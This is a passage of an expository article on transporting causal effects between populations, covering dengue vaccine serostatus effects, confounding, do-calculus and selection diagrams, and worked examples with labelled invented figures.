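# Transporting causal effects from one setting to another: when experimental results generalise and when they do not

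## What it means to carry a causal effect to a new setting

Transportability is the theory and practice of using an experiment in one setting, the source, to predict what a treatment would do in another, the target. Epidemiologists, economists, statisticians and computer scientists all work on this problem, because even a well-run experiment can produce an average effect that is wrong for another setting.

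The first licensed dengue vaccine, CYD-TDV (sold as Dengvaxia), is a clear example. Its two large placebo-controlled trials enrolled over 30,000 children aged 2 to 16 in ten countries where dengue is common. Among those aged 9 to 16, the vaccine cut hospitalisations for dengue by about 81% over 25 months, according to Wilder-Smith, Hombach and colleagues in *Deliberations of the SAGE working group*, a report by advisers to the World Health Organization. In *Effect of Dengue Serostatus on Dengue Vaccine Safety and Efficacy*, Sridhar and colleagues (2018) split the children by whether they had already had dengue before the first dose. Among previously infected children aged 9 to 16, 0.38% of the vaccinated were hospitalised with dengue within five years, against 1.88% of the controls. Among children who had never had dengue, the vaccinated were hospitalised more often than the controls, at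 1.57% against 1.09%. A likely reason is that the vaccine acts like a silent first infection. Second infections are more dangerous than first ones, so when a vaccinated child who has never had dengue catches it, that infection may be as dangerous as a second one.

The average effect therefore depends on the mix of children. Let p be the share of the target's children who have already had dengue. Per 100 children vaccinated, the change in hospitalisations over five years is

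−1.50 × p + 0.48 × (1 − p).

With p at 80%, this gives about 11,000 fewer hospitalisations per million children, the figure that Wilder-Smith and colleagues also report. With p at 20%, it gives about 800 more. The sign changes near 24%, but that threshold is rough because the estimate of harm in this age group is imprecise and the researchers had to infer most children's infection history from later blood samples. The data for this age group are compatible with no harm at all, though the evidence of harm is firmer across all ages from 2 to 16. The calculation also assumes that children in the target setting encounter dengue as often as the children in the trials did. The randomisation was sound and the trial average was right for the trial's children, but it would mislead a health ministry whose children were different.

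### Causal effects and confounding

A causal effect compares two outcomes that the same person could have. A patient's potential outcomes are Y(1), the outcome with the treatment, and Y(0), the outcome without it. The effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody observes both outcomes, so researchers estimate the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the mean over some population. This average depends on which population is used.

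In a randomised trial, researchers assign the treatment at random. The two groups otherwise differ only by luck, so the difference between their mean outcomes estimates the average effect. Without randomisation, some factor may influence both who gets the treatment and how they fare, which is called confounding. Glymour (2026), in *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, illustrates this with a 1986 comparison of two ways to remove kidney stones. Open surgery cleared the stones in 78.0% of patients, and PCNL, a less invasive procedure, in 82.6%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93.1% against 86.7%) and large ones (73.0% against 68.8%). Doctors had given PCNL mostly to patients with small stones, which are easier to clear by any method.

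The other common notation for causal effects makes this mistake easy to express. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among people who happened to get treatment x. P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if someone gave x to everybody. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines do(x) using a model in which one equation determines each variable. The operation deletes the equation for the treatment, sets the treatment to x, and leaves every other equation unchanged. In the kidney stone example, the deleted equation represents the doctors' habit of matching treatment to stone size. About 51% of all the patients had small stones, so if stone size is the only confounder, the chance of success under do(surgery) is 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0%, or about 83%. Under do(PCNL) it is about 78%, so surgery ranks above PCNL, the reverse of their order under P(y | x).

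Potential outcomes and do(x) are two notations for the same idea. P(Y = y | do(x)) is the probability that Y(x), the potential outcome under x, equals y.

### Internal and external validity

The psychologist Donald Campbell and the statistician Julian Stanley gave the two things that can go wrong their standard names. In their 1963 *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this particular experiment, and it fails when there is confounding. External validity concerns which other populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect extends to, and the dengue arithmetic shows how it can fail.

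It is easy to mistake a real difference in effect between settings for a flaw in an experiment. *Towards new TB vaccines* recounts how the tuberculosis vaccine BCG gave 77% protection in a trial of British schoolchildren, 16% in Puerto Rico, and none in a trial of some 73,000 people in India. Until the Indian result came out in 1980, researchers had attributed much of the disagreement to differences in trial design, but the effect itself may have varied from place to place.

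An effect modifier is a characteristic that the size of a treatment effect depends on, such as past infection for the dengue vaccine. Past infection was not a confounder in the trials, because the vaccine was assigned at random. An effect modifier can make the average effect differ between two settings only when it is more common in one than in the other. A vaccine that helps some children and harms others will still have the same average effect in two places with the same mix of children, other things being equal.

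A mediator is a variable through which the treatment acts. Exercise lowers the risk of a heart attack partly by lowering cholesterol, so cholesterol mediates the effect. Two groups that start out alike can still respond differently if exercise lowers cholesterol more in one setting than in the other.

### Causal diagrams

Researchers represent beliefs of this kind in causal diagrams, where each point is a variable and each arrow is a direct influence. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it rules out any direct influence. A double-headed arrow joins two variables that share an unmeasured cause. If the kidney-stone researchers had not recorded stone size, a careful diagram would have had a double-headed arrow between treatment and success.

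A rule called d-separation can be used to work out from a diagram which variables should be statistically independent of each other. The rule concerns paths, which are routes along the arrows regardless of the direction they point. Two arrows on a path can meet at a variable in one of three arrangements.

- A chain: exercise → cholesterol → heart attack. The ends are associated. Comparing only people with the same cholesterol blocks this path, and an analyst who does so while looking for the full benefit of exercise will underestimate it.
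- A fork: treatment ← stone size → success. Stone size creates an association between treatment and success over and above anything the treatment does. Holding stone size fixed removes it.
- A collider: healthcare work → COVID test ← severe illness. This path is blocked to begin with, and holding the middle variable fixed opens it. Early in the pandemic, tests went disproportionately to healthcare workers and to the very ill. A tested person who was not a healthcare worker had therefore often got the test by being very ill, and in the test data healthcare work looked like a protection against severe COVID.

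In general, a set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no downstream effects in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, they are d-separated, which means they are independent once Z is held fixed, however strong or weak the arrows are. Variables joined by an open path may be associated, but need not be. This is useful for transport because the differences between two settings can also be added to the diagram as variables. The same rule then shows which characteristics, once held fixed, make the outcome independent of those differences.

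### Generalising and transporting

*A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2023) distinguishes generalising a result from transporting it, though people often use "generalise" for both. Researchers generalise a result when the study population is a subset of the target population, as when they extend a result from one region to the whole country. They transport it when the study population lies at least partly outside the target population, as when they apply a result from one county to another.

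In a nested design, the trial sits inside a sample from the target population, and the researchers know what fraction of the non-participants they sampled. In a non-nested design, they combine a finished trial with a separate sample of non-participants, often from insurance claims or medical records, without knowing that fraction. *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* (Dahabreh, Haneuse and colleagues, 2019) shows that whose average effect researchers can estimate depends on whether they know the fraction. Suppose a trial has 1,000 participants and the researchers also have records on 500 people who did not take part. If those 500 are one in ten of all non-participants, trial participants make up a sixth of the population. If they are one in a hundred, participants make up about 2%. Without the fraction, researchers can't weight the two groups correctly,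 so they can't estimate the average effect for the whole population. They can still estimate the average effect for the non-participants, because it depends only on what the non-participants are like.

The two distinctions match only roughly, since one is about who belongs to the target and the other is about sampling. The calculation is much the same either way. For each kind of person z, we multiply the mean outcome under the treatment in the trial by the share of such people in the target, P*(z), and then add up the products. The star marks quantities that belong to the target. Dahabreh and colleagues also point out that analysts of non-nested data often assume, without saying so, that a convenience sample from a records database is a random sample of the people they care about.

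The calculation also requires overlap, meaning that the trial includes every relevant kind of person found in the target. Degtiar and Rose give the example of a cancer trial with no African American patients and a clinic that has many. The absence of these patients from the trial affects this calculation only if race modifies the treatment's effect, in which case the trial provides no estimate of the effect for them.

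### Covariate shift and conditional shift

Covariate shift is a difference between settings in the distribution of measured characteristics, so P*(z) ≠ P(z). Conditional shift is a difference in the distribution of outcomes under the same treatment among people with the same measured characteristics, so P*(y | do(x), z) ≠ P(y | do(x), z). Reweighting corrects for covariate shift if the settings overlap in z, but it doesn't correct for conditional shift, which most transport methods assume is absent.

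Machine learning applies the same two ideas to prediction, usually with no treatment involved. For a model that predicts y from inputs z, covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs, and conditional shift is a change in the distribution of outcomes given the same inputs, so that P*(y | z) differs from P(y | z).

Whether a difference between settings counts as a covariate shift or a conditional shift depends partly on which variables researchers measured. When regulators first licensed the dengue vaccine, the trials had shown extra hospitalisations only among children aged 2 to 5, and nobody knew whether the cause was their age or the fact that fewer of them had already had dengue. The company sought a licence for ages 9 and up. An analyst who knew only the children's ages would expect nine-year-olds to respond the same way everywhere, so a different response in a country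 with little past dengue would look like a conditional shift. If the data also included infection history, much of that difference would be a covariate shift.

Some differences remain even then. The Philippines had vaccinated over 830,000 schoolchildren by the time the risk became public. In *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*, Flasche, Wilder-Smith and colleagues (2019) applied the trial results to these children. Assuming that 85% had already had dengue, they estimated that the vaccine prevented about 18 hospitalisations for each one it caused. They did not give absolute numbers of cases because hospitalisation rates had varied so much between trial sites that they did not trust those rates for the Philippines. Only about 44% of the Filipino children had received all three doses, compared with nearly all the trial children,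 so the researchers also had to assume that one or two doses have the same effect as three. Better data on the children's past infections would not resolve either problem.

### From standardisation to stated assumptions

Weighting group-specific results by another population's make-up is older than the theory of transport. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, begin their history with the actuary F. G. P. Neison. In January 1844, Neison objected to comparing English districts by their average age at death, because no two districts had the same mix of ages. He recalculated each district's figure as if the district had London's age distribution. Demographers call this method direct standardisation, and the dengue sum above uses it.

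How well the method works depends on the choice of groups. In 1882 the Danish economist Harald Westergaard counted 341 deaths among Danish doctors over several decades. National death rates for their ages would have produced 301, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. But many doctors lived in Copenhagen, where death rates were high. The rates for the districts where they lived would have produced 392 deaths, more than the number he counted.

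Standardisation became less common in the computer age, as researchers turned to regression models to control for confounders and some leading epidemiologists held that science generalises to abstract laws, not to particular places. Social scientists usually relied on lists of threats to an experiment's validity. Campbell and Stanley listed twelve, eight internal and four external. The external threats are a pretest that changes how people respond to the treatment, a selection of participants that interacts with the treatment, artificial experimental arrangements, and interference between several treatments given to the same people. The selection threat is another name for effect modification. Such a list helps researchers find reasons to doubt a result, but gives them no way to tell when those doubts have been answered.

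Pearl and Bareinboim make this complaint, and in work published from 2011 onwards they proposed replacing lists of threats with "licensing assumptions", formal conditions which, if true, permit the transfer of a result. They argue that researchers had preferred threats because citing one looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. Stating assumptions also requires a formal language for describing how two populations differ, which causal diagrams provide. Keiding and Clayton agree that a formal treatment was overdue, but add that many epidemiologists had long understood that the right adjustment depends on the causal story.

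Direct standardisation is one of many transport formulas, and it can be the wrong one. Differences in age between two populations may themselves result from differences in mortality, in which case adjusting for age would remove part of what the comparison was meant to measure. Keiding and Clayton found no nineteenth-century writer who raised this possibility. To choose the formula, Pearl and Bareinboim mark a causal diagram wherever the two settings may differ, which makes it a selection diagram, and then apply algebraic rules called the do-calculus.

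## A trial in Los Angeles applied to New York

Pearl and Bareinboim explain their method with a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result researchers want to use in New York. The trial measures the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y and records a third variable, Z, whose distribution differs between the two cities. The researchers cannot run an experiment in New York and have only observational data from there. Pearl and Bareinboim give three versions of the example, in which Z is age, language skill, and a biomarker that the treatment changes. Each version needs a different formula to predict the effect in New York correctly. Their papers give no figures for the two cities, so those used below are invented.

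### When the cities differ in age

Suppose the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points in young people and by 30 points in old people. Los Angeles is 70% young, so the average effect there is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 points. New York is 40% young. If people of the same age respond the same way in both cities, the average effect in New York is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22 points.

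This is direct standardisation again. In symbols, with Σ_z meaning a sum over all values of z,

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

The first factor comes from the trial and the second from a New York census. The formula gives the chance of recovery at one setting of the treatment, so the effect is the difference between its values with and without treatment.

The arithmetic is easy, but it assumes that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. Pearl and Bareinboim ask what justifies this assumption for age, and whether it would be just as reasonable for any other variable on which the cities differ. To answer, they needed a way to write down how two settings differ.

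### Selection diagrams and S-admissible sets

They start with a causal diagram that both settings share. In its underlying model, a function f determines each variable from the variables with arrows into it and from unmeasured background factors U. If a variable's f or the distribution of its U might differ between the settings, they add a selection variable, S, to the diagram, with an arrow to that variable. The result is called a selection diagram.

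In the age story, arrows run from age to treatment (older people seek it more often), from age to outcome, and from treatment to outcome. A double-headed arrow between treatment and outcome represents possible unmeasured confounding outside the trial. The only selection variable points to age.

As in any causal diagram, the missing arrows are the strong assumptions. If the researchers draw no S pointing to the outcome, they assume that recovery depends on treatment, age and background factors in the same way in both cities. A missing S can make their prediction wrong, while an unnecessary one can at worst make them give up on a result they could have used. If they draw an S for every variable, they don't assume that the cities have anything in common, and the trial is no help.

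S works like a switch, with the value s* standing for the target, so P*(y | do(x)) is the same thing as P(y | do(x), s*). The question of whether the effect differs between cities then becomes a question about whether Y depends on S, which d-separation can answer. A set of variables Z is S-admissible if, after deleting every arrow into X, holding Z and X fixed makes Y independent of S. For such a set,

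P*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z).

Deleting the arrows into X represents the intervention. In the age diagram, every remaining path from S to the outcome goes through age. Holding age fixed blocks these paths, so age is S-admissible.

Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect transportable if the trial, the observations from both settings and the selection diagram together determine a single value for it in the target. An effect is directly transportable if it is the same in both settings, and trivially transportable if researchers could work it out from observations in the target alone. Researchers can often solve harder problems by splitting an effect into parts that are each directly or trivially transportable.

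### The three rules of the do-calculus

The do-calculus, which Pearl published in 1995, is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Each rule applies only if a certain independence holds in an altered version of the diagram. Below, Y ⊥ Z | X, W means that X and W d-separate Y from Z, where W is any other variables the analyst holds fixed.

- **Rule 1, dropping an observation.** If Y ⊥ Z | X, W after deleting all arrows into X, then P(y | do(x), w, z) = P(y | do(x), w). An analyst who has set x and knows w can ignore z if it carries no further information about y.
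- **Rule 2, swapping an action for an observation.** If Y ⊥ Z | X, W after deleting all arrows into X and all arrows out of Z, then P(y | do(x), w, do(z)) = P(y | do(x), w, z). If Z and Y are associated only through the effects of Z, then seeing z is as good as setting it.
- **Rule 3, dropping an action.** If Y ⊥ Z | X, W after deleting all arrows into X and all arrows into those members of Z that are not causes, direct or indirect, of anything in W, then P(y | do(x), w, do(z)) = P(y | do(x), w). Setting z makes no difference to y if the action has no way of reaching it.

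The kidney stone calculation used Rule 2. If stone size is the only confounder, then among patients with stones of the same size, the success rate of those who happened to have surgery equals the rate under do(surgery).

S is a variable in the diagram, so the rules apply to it too. Pearl (2012) points out in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* that the algebra has a different goal in transport. To get a causal effect from observations alone, researchers use the rules to remove every do from the expression. To transport an effect, they use the rules to get do and S into separate terms. They can estimate a term without S from the trial and a term without do by observing the target, but a term with both would take an experiment in the target.

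For the age story, the derivation has five lines.

1. P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*), because s* stands for New York.
2. = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*), which splits the population by age.
3. = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s*), by Rule 1, because age is S-admissible.
4. = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | s*), by Rule 3, because the treatment doesn't change anyone's age.
5. = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), which is the same thing in star notation.

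The third line uses the assumption of equal responses at equal ages. This assumption now follows from the absence of an arrow from S to the outcome, and a critic who thinks the arrow belongs there can say what it would represent. The same five lines work for any S-admissible set of variables measured before treatment.

### When language skill stands in for age

Now suppose that both studies recorded language skill instead of age. Language skill is correlated with age but has no effect on treatment or recovery. The two cities have the same age distribution, 70% young, and the treatment still adds 10 points for the young and 30 for the old. The difference is that New Yorkers acquire the skill earlier in life.

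| Invented figures | Los Angeles | New York |
|---|---|---|
| High skill among the young | 20% | 60% |
| High skill among the old | 80% | 90% |
| High skill overall | 38% | 69% |
| Effect among the highly skilled | 22.6 points | 17.8 points |
| Effect among the less skilled | 11.9 points | 11.9 points |
| Average effect | 16 points | 16 points |

The researchers can see the skill levels in both cities and the trial's effects at each level in Los Angeles. If they reweight by skill as they did by age, they get 0.69 × 22.6 + 0.31 × 11.9, or about 19.3 points. The true effect in New York is still 16 points, because age determines how people respond and the age mix is the same as before.

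The error comes from the highly skilled group. In Los Angeles 63% of the highly skilled are old, so they respond strongly. In New York only 39% are, because so many young people have the skill too. (The less skilled happen to respond equally in both cities because about 90% of them are young in each.)

In the selection diagram, S points to skill, and the only path from S to the outcome is S → skill ← age → outcome. Skill is a collider on this path and blocks it as long as nobody holds skill fixed. The empty set is therefore S-admissible, and Rule 1 removes S at once:

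P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*) = P(y | do(x)).

The effect is directly transportable. Adjusting for skill opens the path and creates a bias that wasn't there before, even though skill is the one thing on which the cities visibly differ. The effect at a given level of skill z does not carry over:

1. P*(y | do(x), z) = Σ_age P*(y | do(x), z, age) P*(age | do(x), z), which splits people of equal skill by age.
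2. = Σ_age P*(y | do(x), age) P*(age | z), because skill adds nothing once age is known (Rule 1) and the treatment changes neither age nor skill (Rule 3).
3. = Σ_age P(y | do(x), age) P*(age | z), by Rule 1 again, because people of the same age respond alike in both cities.

The last factor is the age mix among people of equal skill, which differs between the cities.

The researchers might know only that skill is a proxy for age, without knowing why New Yorkers have more of it. Perhaps New Yorkers acquire it at the same ages as people in Los Angeles, and New York has more old people. In that case, only about 18% of New Yorkers could be young if 69% are highly skilled, and the true effect would be about 26.3 points. Reweighting by skill would move the estimate in the right direction but not nearly far enough. Alternatively, skill itself might change how people respond, perhaps because they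 need to read the instructions. Skill would then have the role that age had in the first story, and the reweighted estimate of 19.3 points would be correct.

So the same trial and the same survey of skill in New York are compatible with an effect of 16, 19.3 or 26.3 points. More data of the same kind would make the researchers surer of the figures they put into the formula, but not of which formula to use. In *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2011) make the general point that the age diagram can produce every joint distribution of treatment, outcome and Z that the skill diagram can, yet the two diagrams require different formulas.

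Records of treatment and outcome from both cities would allow a partial check. If the cities differ only in Z, and Z is what matters, then people with the same treatment and the same Z should have the same outcomes in both sets of records. A mismatch would rule out that exact diagram but not the formula, because unmeasured confounding can produce the same mismatch, without changing the effect, when people in the two cities differ in how they take up the treatment.

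### When the treatment changes the biomarker

In the last version, Z lies between treatment and outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim's example is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement used in place of an outcome that is slow or expensive to observe. Suppose a long trial shows that cholesterol is a good predictor of heart disease. Manufacturers rush to sell products that lower cholesterol, which changes cholesterol levels and may change how they respond to the original drug. Researchers then want to know what the drug does under the new conditions without running another long trial. The source and target could be one city at two different times, but New York can still serve as the target.

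The drug affects heart attacks partly through cholesterol and partly in other ways. Outside the trial, unmeasured factors may influence both who takes the drug and who has a heart attack, but no such factor links the drug to cholesterol or cholesterol to heart attacks. S points to cholesterol, because the drug lowers it less reliably in New York. The trial in Los Angeles found these risks:

| Invented ten-year risk of a heart attack | Low cholesterol | High cholesterol |
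|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 5% | 15% |
| Without the drug | 10% | 20% |

In the trial, 80% of the treated and 30% of the untreated ended up with low cholesterol. Their overall risks were 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7% and 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%, so the drug lowered the risk by 10 percentage points. In New York only 50% of those who take the drug have low cholesterol, against 30% of those who don't. With these weights the risks are 10% and 17%, so the drug lowers the risk by 7 percentage points.

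The derivation is short.

1. P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)), which splits people by the cholesterol level they have after treatment.
2. = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)), by Rule 1, because cholesterol is S-admissible.
3. = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x), by Rule 2, because nothing confounds the drug and cholesterol.

The first factor on the last line is directly transportable from the trial. The second is trivially transportable because New York's own records show how cholesterol differs between people who take the drug and people who don't.

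The formulas from the other two stories both fail here. Carrying the trial result over unchanged gives 10 points but ignores the drug's weaker effect on cholesterol. The age formula gives 5 points whatever New York's cholesterol levels are. It applies the same weights, P*(z), to the treated and the untreated, so it leaves out all the benefit of lowering cholesterol.

The third line also depends on why cholesterol differs in New York. If people who take the drug there also eat differently, P*(z | x) partly reflects their diet. Pearl and Bareinboim suggest then running a second randomised experiment to measure the drug's effect on cholesterol directly. A trial that measured cholesterol would still be much quicker than one that measured heart attacks.

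Longer chains can reduce the work in the target even further. Suppose the drug changes W, W changes Z, and Z changes the outcome, with the cities differing only in how Z responds to W. Pearl and Bareinboim derive

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P(w | do(x)) P*(z | w).

The only quantity now needed from New York is P*(z | w), so a study there need not record who took the drug or what their outcomes were.

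### Hidden causes of the biomarker and the outcome

All this assumes that cholesterol and heart attacks share no unmeasured cause. Suppose instead that half the people in each city have an unmeasured trait that raises both cholesterol and the risk of a heart attack. Carriers have a 40% risk of a heart attack and everyone else has a 4% risk. The drug lowers cholesterol but doesn't change the risk of a heart attack, so the overall risk is 22% with or without it.

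In the Los Angeles trial, 60% of treated carriers and 20% of other treated people have high cholesterol. The risk of a heart attack is 31% among treated people with high cholesterol and 16% among those with low cholesterol, because people with high cholesterol are more likely to be carriers. The drug lowers cholesterol more effectively in New York, where only 20% of treated people have high levels, against 40% in Los Angeles. The biomarker formula therefore predicts a risk of 0.2 × 31% + 0.8 × 16% = 19% for treated New Yorkers. If cholesterol among the untreated is the same in both cities, the formula correctly predicts a 22% risk for untreated New Yorkers. An analyst would conclude that the drug prevents heart attacks in 3 of every 100 people, although it actually prevents none.

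In the diagram, cholesterol is now a collider on the path S → cholesterol ← trait → heart attack, so holding it fixed opens that path. Leaving cholesterol out doesn't help if it might also affect the heart, because S could then influence the outcome through cholesterol, so no S-admissible set is left. A theorem in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) implies that no formula can recover the effect from these data if unmeasured factors also confound the drug and heart attacks in New York. If nothing confounds them, a plain comparison of New Yorkers who do and don't take the drug still gives the right answer.

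Randomising the drug does not remove this problem, because it does not randomise people's cholesterol after treatment. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* describes the same pattern in studies that use a surrogate for survival. Low-risk patients tend to do better than high-risk patients on both the surrogate and survival, so the two are correlated even if the treatment's effects on them are unrelated.

*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a drug that regulators approved because it suppressed ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat associated with cardiac death. Later trials found that the drug increased cardiac deaths. The paper lists three possible explanations for such reversals. There might be a hidden common cause, the drug might do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate (here, arrhythmia),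 or it might improve the surrogate in some patients and the outcome in others. We cannot tell from the reversal alone which of these happened.

Pearl (2011), in *Principal Stratification*, argues that any definition of a surrogate has to mention a change in conditions, because if nothing changes, a simple correlation is enough to predict the outcome. He therefore objects to a criterion by the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin, under which the treatment may affect the outcome if and only if it affects the surrogate. That criterion refers only to what happens within the original study. Pearl and Bareinboim, in *External Validity and Transportability*, instead define Z as a surrogate if observing Z in the target is enough to transport the effect without measuring the outcome again, whatever caused Z to change. Cholesterol meets this definition in the first set of invented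 figures but fails it once the hidden trait is present, though it predicts heart attacks within the trial in both cases.

### Differences in who takes the treatment and in how they respond

Sometimes S points to the treatment. New York doctors might prescribe the drug mainly to the very ill, while Los Angeles doctors prescribe it to anyone who asks. This changes the observed association between treatment and outcome, but not what would happen if an experimenter set the treatment. Under do(x), the arrows into X disappear, so an S that reaches the outcome only through X is no longer connected to the outcome. The empty set is S-admissible with respect to this S, so researchers can ignore this difference between the cities.

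If S points directly to the outcome Y, the effect found in Los Angeles usually can't be transported to New York. No variable lies between S and Y, so holding other variables fixed can't separate them. This diagram applies if, for example, New York hospitals give better aftercare that nobody recorded, or if the treatment works in one city and not at all in the other.

The exception is an effect that researchers can work out using only data from the target. If New Yorkers take the treatment for reasons unrelated to their prospects, then P*(y | do(x)) = P*(y | x), and the difference in outcomes between the cities is irrelevant because the researchers don't use the Los Angeles outcomes. The same is true if they can measure and adjust for all the confounders in New York, as with kidney stone size.

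When unmeasured factors do confound treatment and outcome, Bareinboim and Pearl prove that transport is impossible by constructing two models that agree on all the available data and disagree about the target. Their models are abstract, but a story can carry them. Suppose half the people in each city have a hidden trait and, left to themselves, exactly those people take the treatment. In Los Angeles a person recovers if they have either the trait or the treatment, but not both. Outside the trial, then, nobody in Los Angeles recovers, while in the trial half of each group does. In New York, researchers observe that everyone recovers. There are two possible explanations:

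- New Yorkers recover if they have both the trait and the treatment, or neither.
- New Yorkers recover whatever they have and whatever they take.

If everyone in New York took the treatment, half would recover under the first explanation and all of them under the second. We could not tell which explanation is right from the Los Angeles trial and the everyday records of both cities, however much data they contained.

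Bareinboim and Pearl also give an algorithm that finds a transport formula whenever one exists. The algorithm allows every variable to modify the effect of every other, so its failures are worst-case results. Researchers willing to assume more, for instance that certain variables don't interact, can sometimes transport an effect that they couldn't transport using the diagram alone.

### Where the diagram comes from

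Pearl and Bareinboim admit that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram. Researchers have to know which variables influence which, and which of those influences work the same way in both places. Researchers usually can't learn the second by comparing the two populations' data, because a change in one mechanism affects every variable downstream of it. Two populations can even have identical data when their mechanisms differ.

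They defend the requirement by arguing that nobody can justify a transfer without some such knowledge, and that any observational study requires similar judgements about omitted factors. They add that even when knowledge is incomplete, the analysis shows which missing facts matter. In the language example, it shows that the researchers need to find out whether New Yorkers are older or just learn earlier. But the result can depend heavily on this judgement, which the trial doesn't test, and a team that drew the wrong arrow would get an estimate that was off by 3 or 10 points even if it derived its formula correctly.

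More recent work tries to get by with less. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2025), in *Transportability without Graphs*, agree that data cannot identify a selection diagram, but they test for something narrower. They look for a set of variables that is S-admissible and also removes all confounding in the target. For such a set, outcomes in the source trial should match outcomes in the target's ordinary records:

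P(y | do(x), z) = P*(y | x, z).

Their method searches for a set with this property and gives no estimate if it finds none. In the language example, if nothing confounded treatment and outcome in New York, the effect among the highly skilled would be 22.6 points in the trial and 17.8 in the records, so skill would fail the test. The overall effect would be 16 points in both, so the method could correctly select no adjustment without using a diagram.

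A match could also arise by accident if confounding in the records cancelled out a real difference between the cities. Lelova and colleagues have to assume that this doesn't happen. They tested the method on simulated data and on an email marketing experiment with about 64,000 customers, in which they altered some of the outcomes so that no valid set existed. When the most heavily altered subgroup was 29% of customers, the method rejected the full set of variables in all 20 runs, even with only 50 customers in the experimental sample. When that subgroup was 15% of customers, the method rejected the full set in 5 of 20 runs with 50 experimental customers and in 10 of 20 with 1,000.

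The test also doesn't help in some cases that a diagram can handle. In the original age example, unmeasured factors may confound treatment and outcome in New York's records. If they do, the records don't match the trial at any age, and the method gives no estimate. A researcher who knew that the cities differ only in age could still reweight the trial by age and get the correct 22 points.

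## Two incomplete experiments combined to predict a third place

In the New York examples, one trial and the city's records supplied all the data the formulas required. Sometimes the target has no records, and no single trial was run in a place similar enough to it. Researchers may still be able to predict the effect by estimating one part of it from one trial and the rest from another.

Suppose a health service wants to know whether text-message reminders (X) would help patients in a new region recover from an infection (Y). The reminders work only by getting patients to take their pills (Z), and pill-taking and recovery share no hidden cause. Nobody has measured anything in the new region, but researchers at two other sites have run randomised trials of the reminders and recorded who took the pills. Site A has the same good phone network as the new region, so its patients respond to reminders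 in the same way, but it has a drug-resistant strain of the infection. Site B has the same ordinary strain as the new region, but its phone network is so poor that few reminders arrive.

| Invented figures | Site A | Site B | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the pills, with reminders | 80% | 60% | 80%, from A |
| Take the pills, without reminders | 30% | 50% | 30%, from A |
| Recover, if they take the pills | 50% | 60% | 60%, from B |
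| Recover, if they don't | 40% | 20% | 20%, from B |
| Effect of reminders on recovery | 5 points | 4 points | 20 points |

In the target, 52% of patients would recover with reminders (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20%) and 32% without them (0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 20%). The effect is 20 percentage points, at least four times the effect in either trial. Reminders did little for recovery in A because the pills hardly worked there, and little in B because few messages got through, but the target has neither problem.

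An average of the two trials' effects would lie between 4 and 5 points, however the analyst weighted them. Meta-analysts, who pool the results of many studies, usually check whether the studies disagree. They would find no cause for concern here because the two effects are almost the same.

### Deriving the formula

Bareinboim (2014), in *Generalizability in Causal Inference*, a doctoral dissertation, works through this case in symbols. Each source gets its own selection diagram. In the diagram for A, S points to recovery. In the diagram for B, S points to pill-taking. Writing P_A and P_B for probabilities in the two sites, the derivation is:

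1. P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x)), which splits patients by whether they take the pills.
2. = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), do(z)) P*(z | do(x)), by Rule 2 of the do-calculus, because nothing confounds pill-taking and recovery.
3. = Σ_z P*(y | do(z)) P*(z | do(x)), by Rule 3, because reminders affect recovery only through the pills.
4. = Σ_z P_B(y | do(z)) P_A(z | do(x)), because B shares the target's response to the pills and A shares its response to reminders.

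Site B randomised the reminders and not the pills, but the same two rules imply that the recovery rate among its trial participants who took the pills equals the rate there would have been if all participants had taken them.

Neither site would be enough alone. The trial in A doesn't show how well the pills work against the ordinary strain. If we had only the trial in B, we would still need to know how the treatment changes the mediator in the target. The target's own records showed this in the cholesterol example, but the target here has no such records, so the trial in A replaces them.

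The trial in B would be just as useful if the reminders had failed there completely, because it contributes only the recovery rates with and without pills. But if either site had published only its overall effect and not who took the pills, the prediction would be impossible.

### How the algorithm finds a formula

With two arrows in the diagram, we can find the right split by eye. For larger diagrams, we can use the algorithm that Bareinboim and Pearl built for a single source and Bareinboim extended to any number of sources. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data-Fusion in Econometrics*, call this kind of analysis data fusion and describe its inputs as a causal question, a model, and a list of the available datasets. For transport, the model is a causal diagram with S variables for each source, and the list records which variables researchers randomised in each place.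 The algorithm needs no numbers, because its output is a formula into which researchers put their estimates afterwards.

It first discards variables that have no influence on the outcome. It then sorts the remaining variables, apart from the treatment, into components. Two variables belong to the same component if a double-headed arrow or a chain of such arrows joins them, meaning that hidden causes link them. A variable with no double-headed arrow forms a component by itself.

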